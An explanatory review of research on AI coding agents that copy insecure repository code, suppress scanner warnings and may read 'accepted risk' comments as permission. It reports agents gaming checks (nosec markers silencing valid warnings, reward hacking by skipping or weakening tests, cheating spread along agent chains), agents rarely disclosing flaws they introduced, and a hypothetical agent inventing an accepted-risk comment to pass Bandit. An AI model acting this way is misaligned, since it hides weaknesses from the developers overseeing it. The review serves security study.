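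GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did both sets of tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did only the C/C++ set. All five ran as agents that could search the repository and run code.

The success rate for backends was 3.4 percentage points lower on average with insecure neighbours than with no neighbours. This is about 10 of the 288 backends that each agent wrote per condition, so the drop for any single agent could be chance, but the rate fell for all three agents, by 2.1 to 4.5 points. Secure neighbours raised the rate by 4.4 points on average, putting it 7.8 points above the rate with insecure neighbours. This gap was widest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 12.5 points, of which 9.0 came from the improvement with secure neighbours.

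In the C/C++ tasks, success rates were on average 35.4 points higher in secure repositories than in insecure ones, with gaps ranging from 25.0 to 49.0 points. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 91% of its attempts when the related code was secure and in 42% when it was insecure. The corresponding backend figure is 7.8 points rather than 3.4, because the C/C++ tasks had no neutral version without related code. For the same reason, these results don't show how much of the 35.4-point gap comes from bad examples doing harm and how much from good examples helping.

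Sun and colleagues suggest that the C/C++ gap is larger because the agents had to use the surrounding code to complete the task. The way the researchers chose the tasks probably contributed too. Of 804 suitable flaws, they kept the 253 with similar code elsewhere in the project, reviewed about 50 of those by hand and ended up with 20. The 35.4 points therefore apply where an agent has similar code to work from, which may not be true of an average programming task.

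The researchers also tested whether insecure code makes agents careless in general. They gave the agents neighbouring backend code whose weaknesses belonged to classes that didn't apply to the new application. The agents' success rates changed little and in no consistent direction, even when the agents were told to follow the existing style. When the neighbouring code had only one class of weakness, the additional flaws in the new code were mostly of that class. So the agents seem to copy particular kinds of flaw where they apply, rather than lower their standards overall.

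### One agent in two versions of OpenSC

The paper includes transcripts of GPT-5.6 Sol working on OpenSC, a smart card project. The agent had to build a file path by adding two bytes to an existing path. The storage for the path has a fixed size, so a safe program first checks that two more bytes will fit.

In both runs, the agent searched the project and found a function that does the same thing for another type of card. In the insecure repository, that function had no length check. The agent copied its logic without adding one, and the test input crashed the program. In the secure repository, the function had the check, the agent said it would apply the block "verbatim", and the attack failed.

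The agent's visible messages don't mention the length check in either run. Its reasoning is encrypted, so it may have considered the check there, but the simplest explanation is that it used the same method both times and was lucky once.

### What different prompts changed

The results so far come from prompts that contained only the task, except in the test with inapplicable weaknesses. The researchers then added a sentence or two to the prompt.

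| Addition to the prompt | Backends with insecure neighbours | Gap in the C/C++ tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 to 4.5 points worse than with no neighbours | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the existing structure and style | Larger drops for all three agents | 39 to 55 points |
| Be careful with existing code and don't bring in its bugs | No drop for Claude Opus 5, a smaller one for GLM 5.3, no change for GPT-5.6 Sol | Narrower for every agent, but still at least 11 points |
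| Follow security best practices | Smaller drops than with the style instruction alone | Narrower for every agent, but up to 32 points |

The style instruction is the most worrying because it is an ordinary request. It doubled GLM 5.3's drop from 4.5 to 9.0 points. It also increased the benefit of secure neighbours, so whether it helps depends on the code the agent finds. With this instruction, five neighbours had a larger effect than one, whether they were secure or insecure.

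Compared with the style instruction, the warning to be careful reduced both the harm from insecure nearby code and the benefit from secure nearby code. The agents apparently relied less on all existing code rather than distinguishing secure from insecure code.

The general security reminder made backends considerably safer even without neighbouring code. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% on the C/C++ tasks in secure repositories but only 68% in insecure ones. An agent that knows how to write the code safely, and is told to, can therefore still fail about a third of the time when the nearest example is insecure.

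### Agents can often name the flaw they have just written

Sun and colleagues also questioned three of the agents about C/C++ code in which the agents had reproduced the old flaw. They asked whether the code contained any bugs in one copy of the conversation, and why the agent had written it that way in another.

| Answer | GPT-6 Astra | GLM 5.3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
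| Identified the flaw when asked about bugs | 75.8% | 69.7% | 64.2% | 69.9% |
| Said it had followed similarly vulnerable code | 78.8% | 75.8% | 75.0% | 76.5% |

An answer to the first question counted only if it identified the specific flaw. But the researchers questioned the agents only about vulnerable code, so we don't know how often the agents would have reported flaws in secure code.

The agents rarely told users about these flaws without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the flaw in the final message of 11.8% of its vulnerable attempts, Claude Opus 5 did so in 5.9%, and the other three agents never did.

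The researchers conclude that agents put consistency with the repository ahead of security. This may be too strong, because an agent can only do that if it notices the conflict while writing the code. An agent that finds a bug when asked to look for one may not have noticed it earlier.

The agent's explanations also don't settle whether it copied the existing code. A model asked why it wrote code a certain way produces a plausible account from the conversation so far, which includes the code it read and the code it wrote. If the two look alike, "I followed the existing function" is a natural answer whether or not it describes what happened inside the model. The agent would probably have given the same answer in the secure version of OpenSC, where following the existing function produced safe code. The evidence for copying comes from comparing repositories that differed only in the related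 code, and the 76.5% figure adds little to it.

The projects' code is public, so the models may have seen it in training, which also complicates the results. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to fetch the original source in half of its C/C++ runs, but the test environment had no network access. GLM 5.3 mentioned remembering the original code in 64% of its readable reasoning. Remembering the code didn't prevent the models from copying insecure code, but it may have affected how much they copied.

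### Exposure, imitation, dilution and priming

An agent in a real repository reads many things that might affect its code, and *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) changed them one at a time. Its benchmark, CASE-Bench, has 145 tasks from 144 published vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects. In each task, a model has to rewrite a missing piece of code from a description that names no attack or defence, as in the ETH study's C/C++ tasks. The researchers then run functional tests and a working exploit on the model's code.

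In most of these experiments, the models received the unfinished file and a selection of other code from the project and answered once, rather than working as agents. The tasks are hard to do safely. Given only the unfinished file, six models wrote working and secure code in 12.6% of attempts, and working but exploitable code in 44.3%.

The researchers started from four ideas about how context could matter, all drawn from earlier work.

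| Mechanism | The idea | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The model sees a safeguard and uses it | Remove one kind of safeguard from a context that has what the task needs | Secure results fell by 3.9 to 8.1 points |
| Imitation | The model sees vulnerable code and copies it | Add one insecure exemplar | Working but exploitable code rose by 6.3 points |
| Dilution | Unrelated code buries the safeguard | Add a lot of irrelevant code, or move the safeguard | Adding code had almost no effect, but position mattered in long contexts |
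| Priming | Security-themed text changes the answer even when it doesn't apply | Add security code from another project | Secure results changed by 0.3 points |

A safeguard here is code that enforces a security rule or defines what is allowed, such as a permission check. Removing a safe function that the project provides caused the largest loss (8.1 points). Part of this loss was unrelated to security, since the function can also help the code work. Of the lost secure answers, 56% to 62% became exploitable, and the rest simply became incorrect.

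The test of imitation is the most relevant to accepted risks. In 74 of the 145 tasks, the project already contained an insecure example, often a similar function with the same weakness that nobody had fixed. When the researchers added one such example to a context that already contained the right safeguard, the share of working but exploitable code rose by 6.3 points, so the safeguard was evidently not enough to cancel the example's effect. The extra text wasn't the cause, because irrelevant code of the same length in the same place raised the share by only 0.6 points.

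The safeguard's position in a long context affected security more than the amount of irrelevant code did. Adding up to 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) of irrelevant code raised the exploitable share by at most 0.9 points. Moving the safeguard to the middle of the context reduced secure results by 5.9 points when the context was 64,000 tokens long, compared with 0.6 points at 4,000.

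An accepted-risk comment could affect new code even though the result for priming was weak. Both involve security-themed text, but the security code added for priming came from another project and had nothing to do with the task, whereas an accepted-risk comment is about the very line that the agent may copy. Another of the experiments indicates that wording can matter. Giving safeguards neutral names throughout the project lowered secure results by 3.1 points, which suggests that models recognise a safeguard partly by a name such as `check_permission`.

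### Agents find the bad example more often than the safeguard

Yu and colleagues also ran real agents on the 145 tasks, using the older models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4. These agents saw the relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of their runs. On tasks whose project contained an insecure exemplar, they saw it in 43% to 51%.

The agents' searches help explain this. In about 71% of queries, the agents named something functional, such as a file format, and in 9% they named a security concept. A search for similar functionality leads to sibling functions, which may share the weakness. The safeguard is often in a different part of the project and looks nothing like the code the agent has to write.

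In OpenEMR, a medical records system, for example, any logged-in user could amend a patient's record because one page didn't check for the right permission. Similar pages had no check either, and the correct rule appeared only on another page. The models wrote this page 18 times with each kind of context. None of the attempts was secure when the models saw only the unfinished file, and at most three were secure when ordinary search methods chose the rest of the context. When the researchers supplied the rule, 12 were secure. Four of the other six checked the permission only after processing the request.

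Agents produced secure code in 34.5% of runs where they saw and used the safeguard, compared with 12.7% of runs where they never saw it. They produced working but exploitable code in 61.6% of runs where they saw an insecure example, compared with 48.4% of runs where they didn't. Nobody controlled what the agents read in these runs, so differences between the tasks may explain some of these gaps. The insertion and removal tests are better evidence of cause.

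An existing weakness can also affect new code that doesn't copy it. In some tasks, the original repair had changed several files, and the researchers left the other files unrepaired. In 14% of the working but exploitable answers to these tasks, the model protected its own code but used an unchecked value from one of those files.

### Why an earlier study found no copying

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) concluded in *SoK*, a survey with its own experiments, that models do not learn vulnerabilities from the examples they see. They gave six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, either the vulnerable or the repaired version of each of 200 short functions from the Big-Vul dataset and asked them to write a new function in the same style. A language model then judged whether the new function had the same type of weakness.

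It found the weakness in 48.7% of the functions written after a vulnerable example and in 45.4% of those written after a repaired one. The difference ranged from 1.0 to 5.5 percentage points across the models and was not statistically significant for any of them.

This is weaker evidence against copying than it looks. With 200 functions per group, a difference for a single model had to be roughly ten points to be significant, so the test would have missed an effect as large as the 7.8-point gap in the ETH backends. All six differences are also in the direction that copying would produce.

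Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent with each other. On average, 47.8 of a model's functions had the weakness only after the vulnerable example, and 31.2 had it only after the repaired one. Wu and colleagues describe this as symmetry, but the difference is almost 17 functions per model, while the percentages imply only six or seven.

The task also made copying unlikely. The main prompt asked for a function that solved a different problem in a different domain, and it forbade copying the exact logic. The weakness in the example may often have been irrelevant to the new function, and the ETH agents hardly reacted to weaknesses that didn't apply to their task. The OpenSC agent, by contrast, had to write almost the same function as the one it found.

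This can't be the whole explanation, because the team also tried three other prompts and reports consistent results for all of them. In one, the team asked for exactly the same coding patterns, including error handling "or lack thereof". The scoring may explain part of the result. The judge found the weakness in 45% of functions written after a *repaired* example, so either the code was very poor or the judge raised many false alarms. False alarms in both groups would hide some of the real difference. The two newer studies avoided this problem by attacking the finished code.

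The newer evidence is stronger for agents in real repositories, where they look for code that resembles their task. The older result still suggests that a single vulnerable snippet may be less of a concern when it has little to do with the new code.

### Insecure instructions and remembered preferences

The researchers in these experiments varied code, but other teams have varied the text a model reads before it writes, which is closer to an annotation than code is.

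*Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) tested ten small models on unfinished web programs. Each program contained a comment, often marked TODO, that told the model to complete it insecurely. The models usually did so, and their code had serious weaknesses far more often than the code they wrote for ordinary tasks. But the ordinary tasks were different programs, most of which left little room for a vulnerability, so Munir and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate the comment's effect.

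The prompt also included an instruction to complete whatever the comments marked, so a model that wrote insecure code was doing what the user had asked. The comment in the stock program records a decision about one line and includes no instruction to write another like it.

Such text can also come from the long-term memory that some chatbots use to carry a user's preferences between conversations. In a July 2026 experiment, researchers stored insecure coding preferences in the memories of ChatGPT, Gemini, Qwen and Grok. The share of vulnerable code rose by 2.7 to 50.3 percentage points. The models also warned about risks more often, but warnings rose by 5.4 to 14.0 points less than vulnerabilities did. Ordinary conversation rarely displaced the stored preferences, but filtering out the risky ones brought the models back to normal.

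A stored preference comes from the user and applies to everything, so it has more authority than a comment in a file. The result is relevant to accepted risks if someone turns an exception into a general rule. For example, an agent might work on the stock program and then save the note "this company's clients use `verify=False`". The note leaves out the internal network, SEC-142 and the review date, and the agent may read it before starting on the payment client.

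### Would an agent copy `verify=False` into the payment client?

The ETH study didn't test missing certificate checks. Its backend weaknesses belong to seven other classes, and its C/C++ flaws all concern memory. But the payment client meets the conditions under which the agents copied. It resembles the stock program, a search for `requests.get` would probably find the existing line, and the weakness applies equally to the new code. A developer might also ask for a client "in the same style as the others", and requests like that made copying worse in both sets of ETH tasks.

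An agent may be less likely to copy disabled certificate checks than the flaw in the OpenSC example. The OpenSC code lacked a check, and an agent can easily reproduce an omission without noticing it. To disable certificate checks, the agent would have to write `verify=False` deliberately. Developers are often warned against this setting, and a model has probably seen those warnings in training. But an agent that avoids the setting could still introduce the weakness if the payment client calls a shared request function from the stock program that disables the checks. The new file would then contain no insecure line.

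The comment after `verify=False` might make an agent more or less likely to copy the line. It names the Bandit check and limits the exception to the internal network, so a careful agent could treat it as a warning not to reuse the line. But it also contains the words "accepted risk", which could make the line look like company policy. Whether an agent imitates code is a separate question from whether it reads an acceptance as permission to repeat the weakness, or whether it would write its own `nosec` marker.

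None of these experiments tested the effect of an annotation separately from the code it annotates. Sun and colleagues compared secure code with insecure code, and Yu and colleagues compared contexts with and without an insecure exemplar, but neither team varied whether the code had a note acknowledging the weakness. Their results show that a weakness left in a repository can lead agents to write similar insecure code. Accepting a weakness therefore carries this risk even if the agent ignores the comment. SEC-142 doesn't cover the chance that the same line will appear in a program that handles payments over the internet.

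To measure what the comment adds, researchers would have to leave `verify=False` in place and change only the words after it.

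## Do AI agents add suppressions and debt comments of their own?

Coding agents can write accepted-risk annotations as well as read them. An agent that has just copied `verify=False` into a new client may still need the file to pass Bandit, and adding a `nosec` marker would suppress the warning. Agents write such markers when asked. It is much less clear how often they do so unasked, because there seems to be no sound published count.

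### Why an agent might silence a warning

Suppose the invented company asks an agent for a second client for its internal stock server, and the agent copies `verify=False`. The code must pass a Bandit scan and a test that connects to the server before it can be merged. If the agent deletes `verify=False`, the code passes the scan but fails to connect, because the company issued the server's certificate itself and `requests` doesn't trust it. To fix this properly, the agent would have to find the right certificate and give `requests` its path. It could instead pass both checks by keeping `verify=False` and adding one comment, `# nosec B501`.

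The checks pass whether the agent suppresses a warning or fixes the code, so an agent told to "make the checks pass" has done what the user asked either way.

Training may push agents in the same direction. Developers often train coding models by rewarding code that passes automated tests, and a model can learn to earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists examples, including weakening a test, marking it to be skipped, and changing the settings of the automated checks. In *Building to the Test* (2026), researchers asked agents to build a software library. Agents that could use the tests while working passed them with a throwaway demo and left the library unused or missing.

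Agents don't always take such shortcuts. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents and searched 504 steps of their work for signs of tampering with tests. The agents edited test files in 445 of those steps but never added a marker to skip a test. However, the tasks called for new tests, so the agents may seldom have had an old failing test to get rid of.

### When suppression is the assigned job

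Some tools are designed to have agents suppress warnings. *AgenticTyper* (2026) describes agents that add type information to old JavaScript projects. If an agent can't resolve a type error without changing what the program does, it inserts `@ts-expect-error`, a marker that silences the error. The agent flags real bugs for a person to review and gives harmless patterns a neutral explanation, so a later reader can tell the two apart.

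In *CodeCureAgent*, Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) present a tool that repairs the warnings it judges true and suppresses those it judges false. They ran it with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, on 1,000 SonarQube warnings from 106 open-source Java projects. For each warning, one agent searches the code, reads the rule's documentation and gives a verdict, and a second agent edits the code based on that verdict. The tool accepts an edit only if the project builds, the warning disappears, no new warnings appear and the project's tests pass.

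| | Judged true, so repaired | Judged false, so suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 696 | 304 |
| Edits that passed every check | 665 (95.6%) | 303 (99.7%) |
| Edits to a single line | 33.2% | 95.1% |
| Correct verdicts among those inspected by hand | 186 of 191 (97.4%) | 81 of 100 (81.0%) |

The agent's verdicts were right for 91.8% of the 291 warnings the researchers inspected. In the other 24 cases, it silenced a valid warning 19 times and tried to repair a false one five times. The model contradicted information it already had in 11 of these cases. In another 11, it had too little information, usually because the rule's documentation was poor.

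About one in five of the inspected suppressions hid a valid warning. The inspected sample had one warning for each rule, so the rate for everyday warnings could differ. Only 31 of the 1,000 warnings were about security, so this is weak evidence about how the tool would handle a finding like B501.

The tool's checks caught at most one of the 19 wrong suppressions, since only one of all 304 suppressions failed them. A suppression comment makes the warning disappear without breaking the build or the tests.

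Joos and colleagues treat a wrong suppression as a missed repair, which they consider better than an unwanted change because the program still behaves as before. That is fair, but a wrong suppression also hides the warning from later scans, and the marker can look like a considered decision. One of the agent's correct suppressions reads `//NOSONAR Intentional param inversion`, and nothing in the comment shows that a model wrote it. The agent could give an equally confident reason for a wrong suppression.

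The researchers told the agent to prefer `//NOSONAR` on a single line to `@SuppressWarnings` on a method or class. This may keep the agent from suppressing warnings across too much code, but `//NOSONAR` covers too many rules.

CodeCureAgent also uses a broad definition of a false warning. Before giving a verdict, the agent considers whether the rule applies, whether the developer may have broken it on purpose, and whether a repair would break something. It could easily classify a weakness that a company knowingly tolerates as false because somebody left it there on purpose. If the agent found "accepted risk SEC-142" beside a warning, it might take the comment as evidence of intent and add a marker of its own, though the researchers didn't test this.

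### How often do agents suppress warnings unasked?

A web page called *code quality signals analysis* covers 4,656 agent sessions, of which 1,304 had errors and a labelled outcome. It classes 71.6% of those 1,304 as ending in a workaround, such as a marker that silences ESLint or a type checker, 18.2% as properly fixed and 10.2% as unresolved. If these figures were right, agents would work around errors about four times as often as they fix them.

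The 71.6% figure is a good reason to do a proper count, but there are also good reasons not to rely on it. The page names no author, doesn't define a workaround and doesn't explain how the sessions were classified. Its most common errors are failing tests, which an ESLint suppression marker can't fix, so either the workarounds include other things or the classification is wrong. It counts 2,283 suppression markers "found across threads", but some of these may have been in the files before the agents opened them. One of its error rates is 114.3%, which the page attributes to sessions having several types of error.

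The larger studies of AI-written code didn't count markers, and one of them may have counted suppressions as repairs. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran ESLint, Pylint and Semgrep on the code before and after each of about 302,600 commits by five AI assistants. The commits removed slightly more code smells (signs of poor maintainability) than they added, 439,817 against 432,748, but they added about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed. Of the added issues the team could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code.

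The team counted an issue as fixed if the analyser reported it before the commit but not after. By default, all three analysers leave out issues suppressed by markers in the code, and the method description doesn't mention turning this setting off. If it was left on, a Pylint warning that an assistant silenced with a comment would have counted as fixed, so some of the 439,817 removals may be suppressions.

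Estimates of security problems in agents' work also vary enormously:

- Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026), in *Trust but Verify?*, found at least one security smell, a pattern that suggests a weakness, in 38.9% of 4,022 agent pull requests. They used a language model as a judge, along with manual analysis.
- Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, searched the added lines for text patterns linked to eight classes of weakness. He found smells in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's.
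- *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, reports that commits left almost entirely to agents introduced vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of human-only commits, as measured by Semgrep.

The first two studies used the same collection of pull requests, so the agents themselves probably don't explain the gap. Supply-chain problems, which concern the outside software a project relies on, made up 82.3% of the smells that Sakib and colleagues found, but Kraishan's eight classes don't include them. Kraishan's data also comes from popular public projects and ends in July 2025, which may be why the results look better than those from *SWE-chat*.

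None of the three gives a number for suppressions. Kraishan's method already searches added lines for text such as TODO, so it could fairly easily count suppressions by searching for `nosec` and `NOSONAR` too. The lack of measurement extends beyond suppressions. Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?*, reviewed 104 sources on technical debt from AI-assisted programming and found no standard benchmark for any of it.

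### TODOs by agents and TODOs about them

Kraishan's study comes closest to counting the debt comments that agents add. Compared with human developers, Codex had a lower density of maintainability problems, Devin had a slightly lower density, and Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code had about the same. But this measure combines TODO-style comments with lines longer than 120 characters, so an agent could write more TODOs than people do and still have a lower density if it wrote fewer long lines.

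Developers also leave debt comments about code that an AI wrote. Al Mujahid and Imran (2026), in *TODO*, searched public Python and JavaScript projects for comments that mention an AI tool and found 6,540 different ones. In 81 of these, developers also admitted technical debt. The most common subject was poor design (33 comments), followed by unfinished code and missing tests (17 each), bugs (11), and documentation (3).

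Of these 81 comments, 21% were about missing tests, compared with about 2% in an earlier study of ordinary debt comments. This suggests that developers often accept AI-written code before checking it, but the sample is small, and developers who mention the AI may be unusually doubtful about its code.

The researchers also sorted the comments by the AI's role. In 34, the developer was unsure about the AI's code or wanted to check it later. In 22, the developer blamed the AI for a problem. In 19, the AI had helped with existing debt, and in the remaining six its role was unclear. One developer kept a Copilot function containing a regex (a pattern for matching text) while admitting "I have no clue what the regex is doing".

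A comment like this is useful to a later agent because it identifies the source of the code and records the doubt. It isn't always clear who wrote a comment, though. The researchers treat one comment in the study, "TODO created by Gemini", as a developer's note, but Gemini could have written it.

### Could a later agent mistake the marker for a human decision?

Suppose the second stock client reaches the main branch with the comment `# nosec B501, accepted risk, internal server`, which the agent made up to get past Bandit. Months later, another agent reviews the file, mistakes the comment for the security team's decision and doesn't report the weakness. A third agent copies the line and its comment into another program. The exception now looks like the repository's policy, although no person approved it.

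There is reasonable evidence that such a marker could get into the code without a person deciding on it. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 71% of the agent-written pull requests in the projects compared had a recorded review, but 58% of those were reviewed only by AI agents. Including the pull requests with no recorded review, about 70% had no recorded human review. Some maintainers will have read the code without commenting, so the true share without human review is probably lower. In *SWE-chat*, agents like Claude Code also stopped to ask the user for clarification in only 3% of turns.

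A later reader often can't tell whether a person or an AI agent wrote a line. Liu and colleagues could identify AI-written commits only where the tool had left its name in the project's history, and they note that many leave no reliable trace. A label on the whole pull request doesn't show who wrote each part either. In agent-assisted work, Sakib and colleagues found that people had introduced 67.6% of the genuine leaked passwords and keys.

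A later agent might treat the marker as a human decision, but this is conjecture. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) has the closest test. Models took over sessions in which a weaker model had cheated on tests or written a false record. To pass, a model had to check the inherited work, repair it and tell the team. Gemini 4 Argon passed 98% of these tests, GPT-6 Astra 84%, Claude Opus 5.5 64% and the small open model gpt-oss-120b 7%.

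Some current models are good at catching another model's shortcuts, while others often let them through. But these models also inherited the weaker model's messages, which an agent that opens `stock.py` months later wouldn't have. The marker can also do harm even if no agent believes it, because some harnesses act on suppression markers.

The last step, in which the weakness spreads to new code, has the most support. Agents copy insecure code from the repositories they work in, and a justification can spread with it. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained models that learned to cheat on tests, then gave code from those models to others as examples. Several models copied the cheating, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while GPT-5.5 almost never did on its first attempt. On hard tasks, the researchers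 also passed code along chains of Gemini agents, each working from the previous agent's output. Comments justifying one form of cheating became more common and more persuasive along the chain. That code cheated on tests rather than silencing security warnings, and the chains began with models that had learned to cheat, so an ordinary `nosec` comment may spread much less readily.

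## Does an agent treat a documented risk as permission?

An agent that reads `accepted risk SEC-142` after `verify=False` could take the comment as permission. It might then leave the weakness out of a review, write the same setting into a new client, or turn off the certificate check in a command it runs. But an agent could do any of these things for other reasons, such as overlooking the weakness or copying nearby code. To show that the agent treats the comment as permission, researchers would have to show that the claim of approval changes what the agent does.

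The experiments described so far varied false assurances, earlier verdicts or the code itself. None of them compared a valid risk acceptance with one that had expired or covered a different system.

### What a risk acceptance authorises

US federal agencies use NIST's Risk Management Framework, under which a senior manager called the authorizing official decides whether the risk of running a computer system is acceptable. This official can attach conditions to the approval and set a date when it ends, but can't delegate the acceptance of the risk.

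FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, has long had a similar process for individual weaknesses. A cloud provider that doesn't want to fix a scanner's finding files a deviation request, which the government approves or rejects. The provider has to argue that the finding is false, that other protections make the risk lower than the scanner's rating, or that a repair would stop the service from working.

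A formal acceptance therefore answers four questions, and the comment in the stock program answers them only in part.

| Question | What the comment in `stock.py` provides |
|---|---|
| Who accepted the risk? | No name, though SEC-142 may lead to one |
| For which system? | Nothing explicit, but the comment is beside one line of the stock program |
| Under which conditions? | "internal network only" |
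| Until when? | "review by June 2025", which may or may not be an end date |

Even with all four answers, the company would only have authorised running the stock program with this weakness on those terms. An agent needs further assumptions to treat that as permission for anything else.

### Three inferences with a missing premise

An agent that treats the recorded risk as approved is assuming that someone with the authority to accept the unchecked connection on the company's behalf did so. The ticket number doesn't prove this, since Thornton's misleading comments also had ticket numbers, all of them invented.

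SEC-142 may also be a real entry that records a different decision. A company can accept a risk in its register, but it can also reduce it, avoid it or pass it to someone else, such as an insurer. The entry might show that the company planned to install a trusted certificate by June 2025, and a developer may have written "accepted" when he meant "known".

The agent might instead assume that a risk accepted in existing code is also accepted in the code it is about to write. That assumption is false for the payment client, because payment traffic leaves the internal network.

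A second client for the same stock server is a harder case, since the weakness and the network would be the same. But companies often tolerate an old weakness because a repair is expensive or might break something that works. Neither reason applies to a new client, because the agent can give it the path of the right certificate from the start. A second client also gives an attacker inside the network another connection to intercept, which the person who accepted the first may never have considered. If the register entry covers every client of the stock server, the acceptance does extend to the new one, but the agent has to read the entry to know this.

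If the agent treats the past acceptance as current, it assumes that the acceptance outlasted its review date and that the facts behind it haven't changed. Some companies let an acceptance lapse unless somebody renews it, while others keep it in force until somebody withdraws it, and "Review by June 2025" fits either policy. Even if the review date were still in the future, the facts could have changed, because a colleague may have moved the server to a public address last week.

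An agent that declares the acceptance void is therefore guessing too, because it can't tell from the passed review date whether anyone did the review.

### The case for deferring to the team

An agent that insisted on all these premises could be insufferable. Teams do make binding decisions about risk, and they often know things that the source code doesn't show, such as where a server is. An agent that reopens every settled decision puts its own judgement above that of its principals, the people or organisations it acts for. It would also keep repeating warnings that developers had already dealt with. After a while they would stop reading the warnings and might miss a new weakness.

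OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, partly supports this view. It compares the model to a conscientious employee, who may politely push back but respects the user's final decision. It also warns that users may get into the habit of approving everything if an agent asks them to confirm trivial actions.

An agent can also demand too much proof. It can rarely verify a comment's claims about a customer, a contract or a network, and it would never finish a task if it distrusted all of them.

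These objections are strong when the agent only has to leave existing code alone. They are much weaker when the agent uses the acceptance to justify something new, because no one has decided to accept the risk there. The company accepted the risk for the stock program but made no decision about payments.

In a review, the agent can also respect the decision to accept the risk and still report the weakness. It could note in one line that the certificate check is still off, that a comment attributes this to SEC-142, and that the review date has passed. The note takes a few seconds to read and doesn't reopen the argument about whether to fix the code.

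### OpenAI's rules for text that an agent finds

In the Model Spec, OpenAI ranks instructions by where they come from. Its own fixed rules are at the top, followed by its system-level rules, the instructions of developers who build on its models, the instructions of users, and default guidelines. Tool output has no authority by default. This includes code comments, because coding agents read source files through tools, so the model should treat any instruction in a comment as information.

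OpenAI makes an exception for coding. A user who asks for a new feature implicitly gives some authority to the repository, and the agent should follow `AGENTS.md` and README files "as well as relevant code comments". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date this clarification to October 2025 and limit it to cases where following these sources matches what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. The notes on the August 2026 update mention no change to this rule, but they mention a few small edits without describing them. That update also clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which could matter when nobody can confirm that a risk was accepted.

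These rules don't fit accepted-risk comments well, because the comments usually contain no instructions. Unlike "Ask the security team before changing this line", "Accepted risk SEC-142" is only a claim that someone accepted a risk. An agent that acts on it as permission has inferred that permission itself, and it can make this mistake even if it treats the comment as information.

For text that might carry some authority, OpenAI distinguishes four situations. The right-hand column is one way to apply them to the invented company.

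| Situation and what the model should do | Possible case |
|---|---|
| Clearly unrelated to the task: ignore it | The agent writes the payment client, which the stock program's exception can't cover |
| Clearly intended and low risk: follow it | The agent reformats `stock.py` and keeps the `nosec` marker where it is |
| Possibly intended, but with possible serious side effects: ask | The agent gets a certificate error from a live server and considers turning off the check |
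| Anything else: make a best guess and state the assumption prominently | The agent reviews `stock.py` and can't open SEC-142 |

One of OpenAI's examples is close to the third case. A user tells the model to follow the security procedures on the company's internal wiki, but an attacker has added instructions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. Even though the user explicitly told the model to follow the page, it should still ask before weakening the company's security. It has even more reason to ask if the only support for such a change is a code comment that the user may never have seen.

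OpenAI also requires an agent to stay within the scope it has agreed on with the user, even if going outside it seems to be in the user's interest. A request to fetch stock figures doesn't obviously permit fetching them over an unchecked connection. A user who asks for a payment client probably won't mention certificates. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes how the ranking also applies to incomplete requests like these, where the agent has to fill in the details and carefully control the effects of its actions.

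OWASP's advice is stricter than OpenAI's, because it recommends treating all repository content as untrusted input. This is partly because OWASP focuses on attackers, whereas OpenAI also has to make ordinary work possible, and an agent that ignored every README wouldn't know how to run the project's tests. An agent could satisfy both by following repository text on how to build and test the code, but asking a person before relying on such text to weaken a protection.

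OpenAI's rules describe what it wants. It acknowledges in the Model Spec that its released models don't yet fully behave this way.

### Why an instruction file is different from a comment

*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa et al., 2026) explains that most harnesses load a project's `AGENTS.md` file (`CLAUDE.md` for Anthropic's Claude Code) when a session starts and keep it in the prompt throughout. By contrast, an agent may never see a particular code comment. The comment's author was also probably explaining one line to colleagues rather than giving agents guidance on the whole project.

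Suppose `AGENTS.md` contained the sentence "New clients for the stock server may skip certificate checks until June 2027 (SEC-142)". That would be a much better reason to write `verify=False` than the comment in `stock.py`, because it addresses the agent, covers new code and sets limits. The sentence could still be wrong, but the agent wouldn't have to apply it to a case it doesn't cover.

OWASP recommends that teams require explicit approval for changes to such files and check existing ones for instructions that weaken security. If a team follows this advice, somebody has reviewed the sentence as an instruction to agents. A reviewer could easily skim past the same words in a comment at the end of a line of code.

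An instruction file isn't always a deliberate policy, because an agent can write the first version. In Claude Code and similar tools, a command such as `/init` makes the agent inspect the repository and draft the file. OpenAI's Codex prompts the agent to summarize the project's coding conventions, among other things. If the existing clients all contain `verify=False`, the agent could record a tolerated weakness as a convention, and every later session would start with it.

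dos Santos and colleagues don't report a case of this, but they do list unreviewed `/init` files among six common faults. They looked for these faults in 100 popular repositories and found 207 instances. The most common, in 62 repositories, was repeating rules that automated tools already enforce.

An instruction file doesn't guarantee obedience either. Anthropic documents that Claude treats both `CLAUDE.md` and the notes it writes for itself as "context, not enforced configuration". Claude Code loads both at the start of every conversation. To block an action regardless of what Claude decides, a developer has to set up a hook that runs before the tool call. Anthropic also warns, in a passage that dos Santos and colleagues quote, that Claude may choose arbitrarily between two contradictory rules. If one line of the file bans unchecked connections and another mentions SEC-142 without limiting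 its scope, the agent could follow either line.

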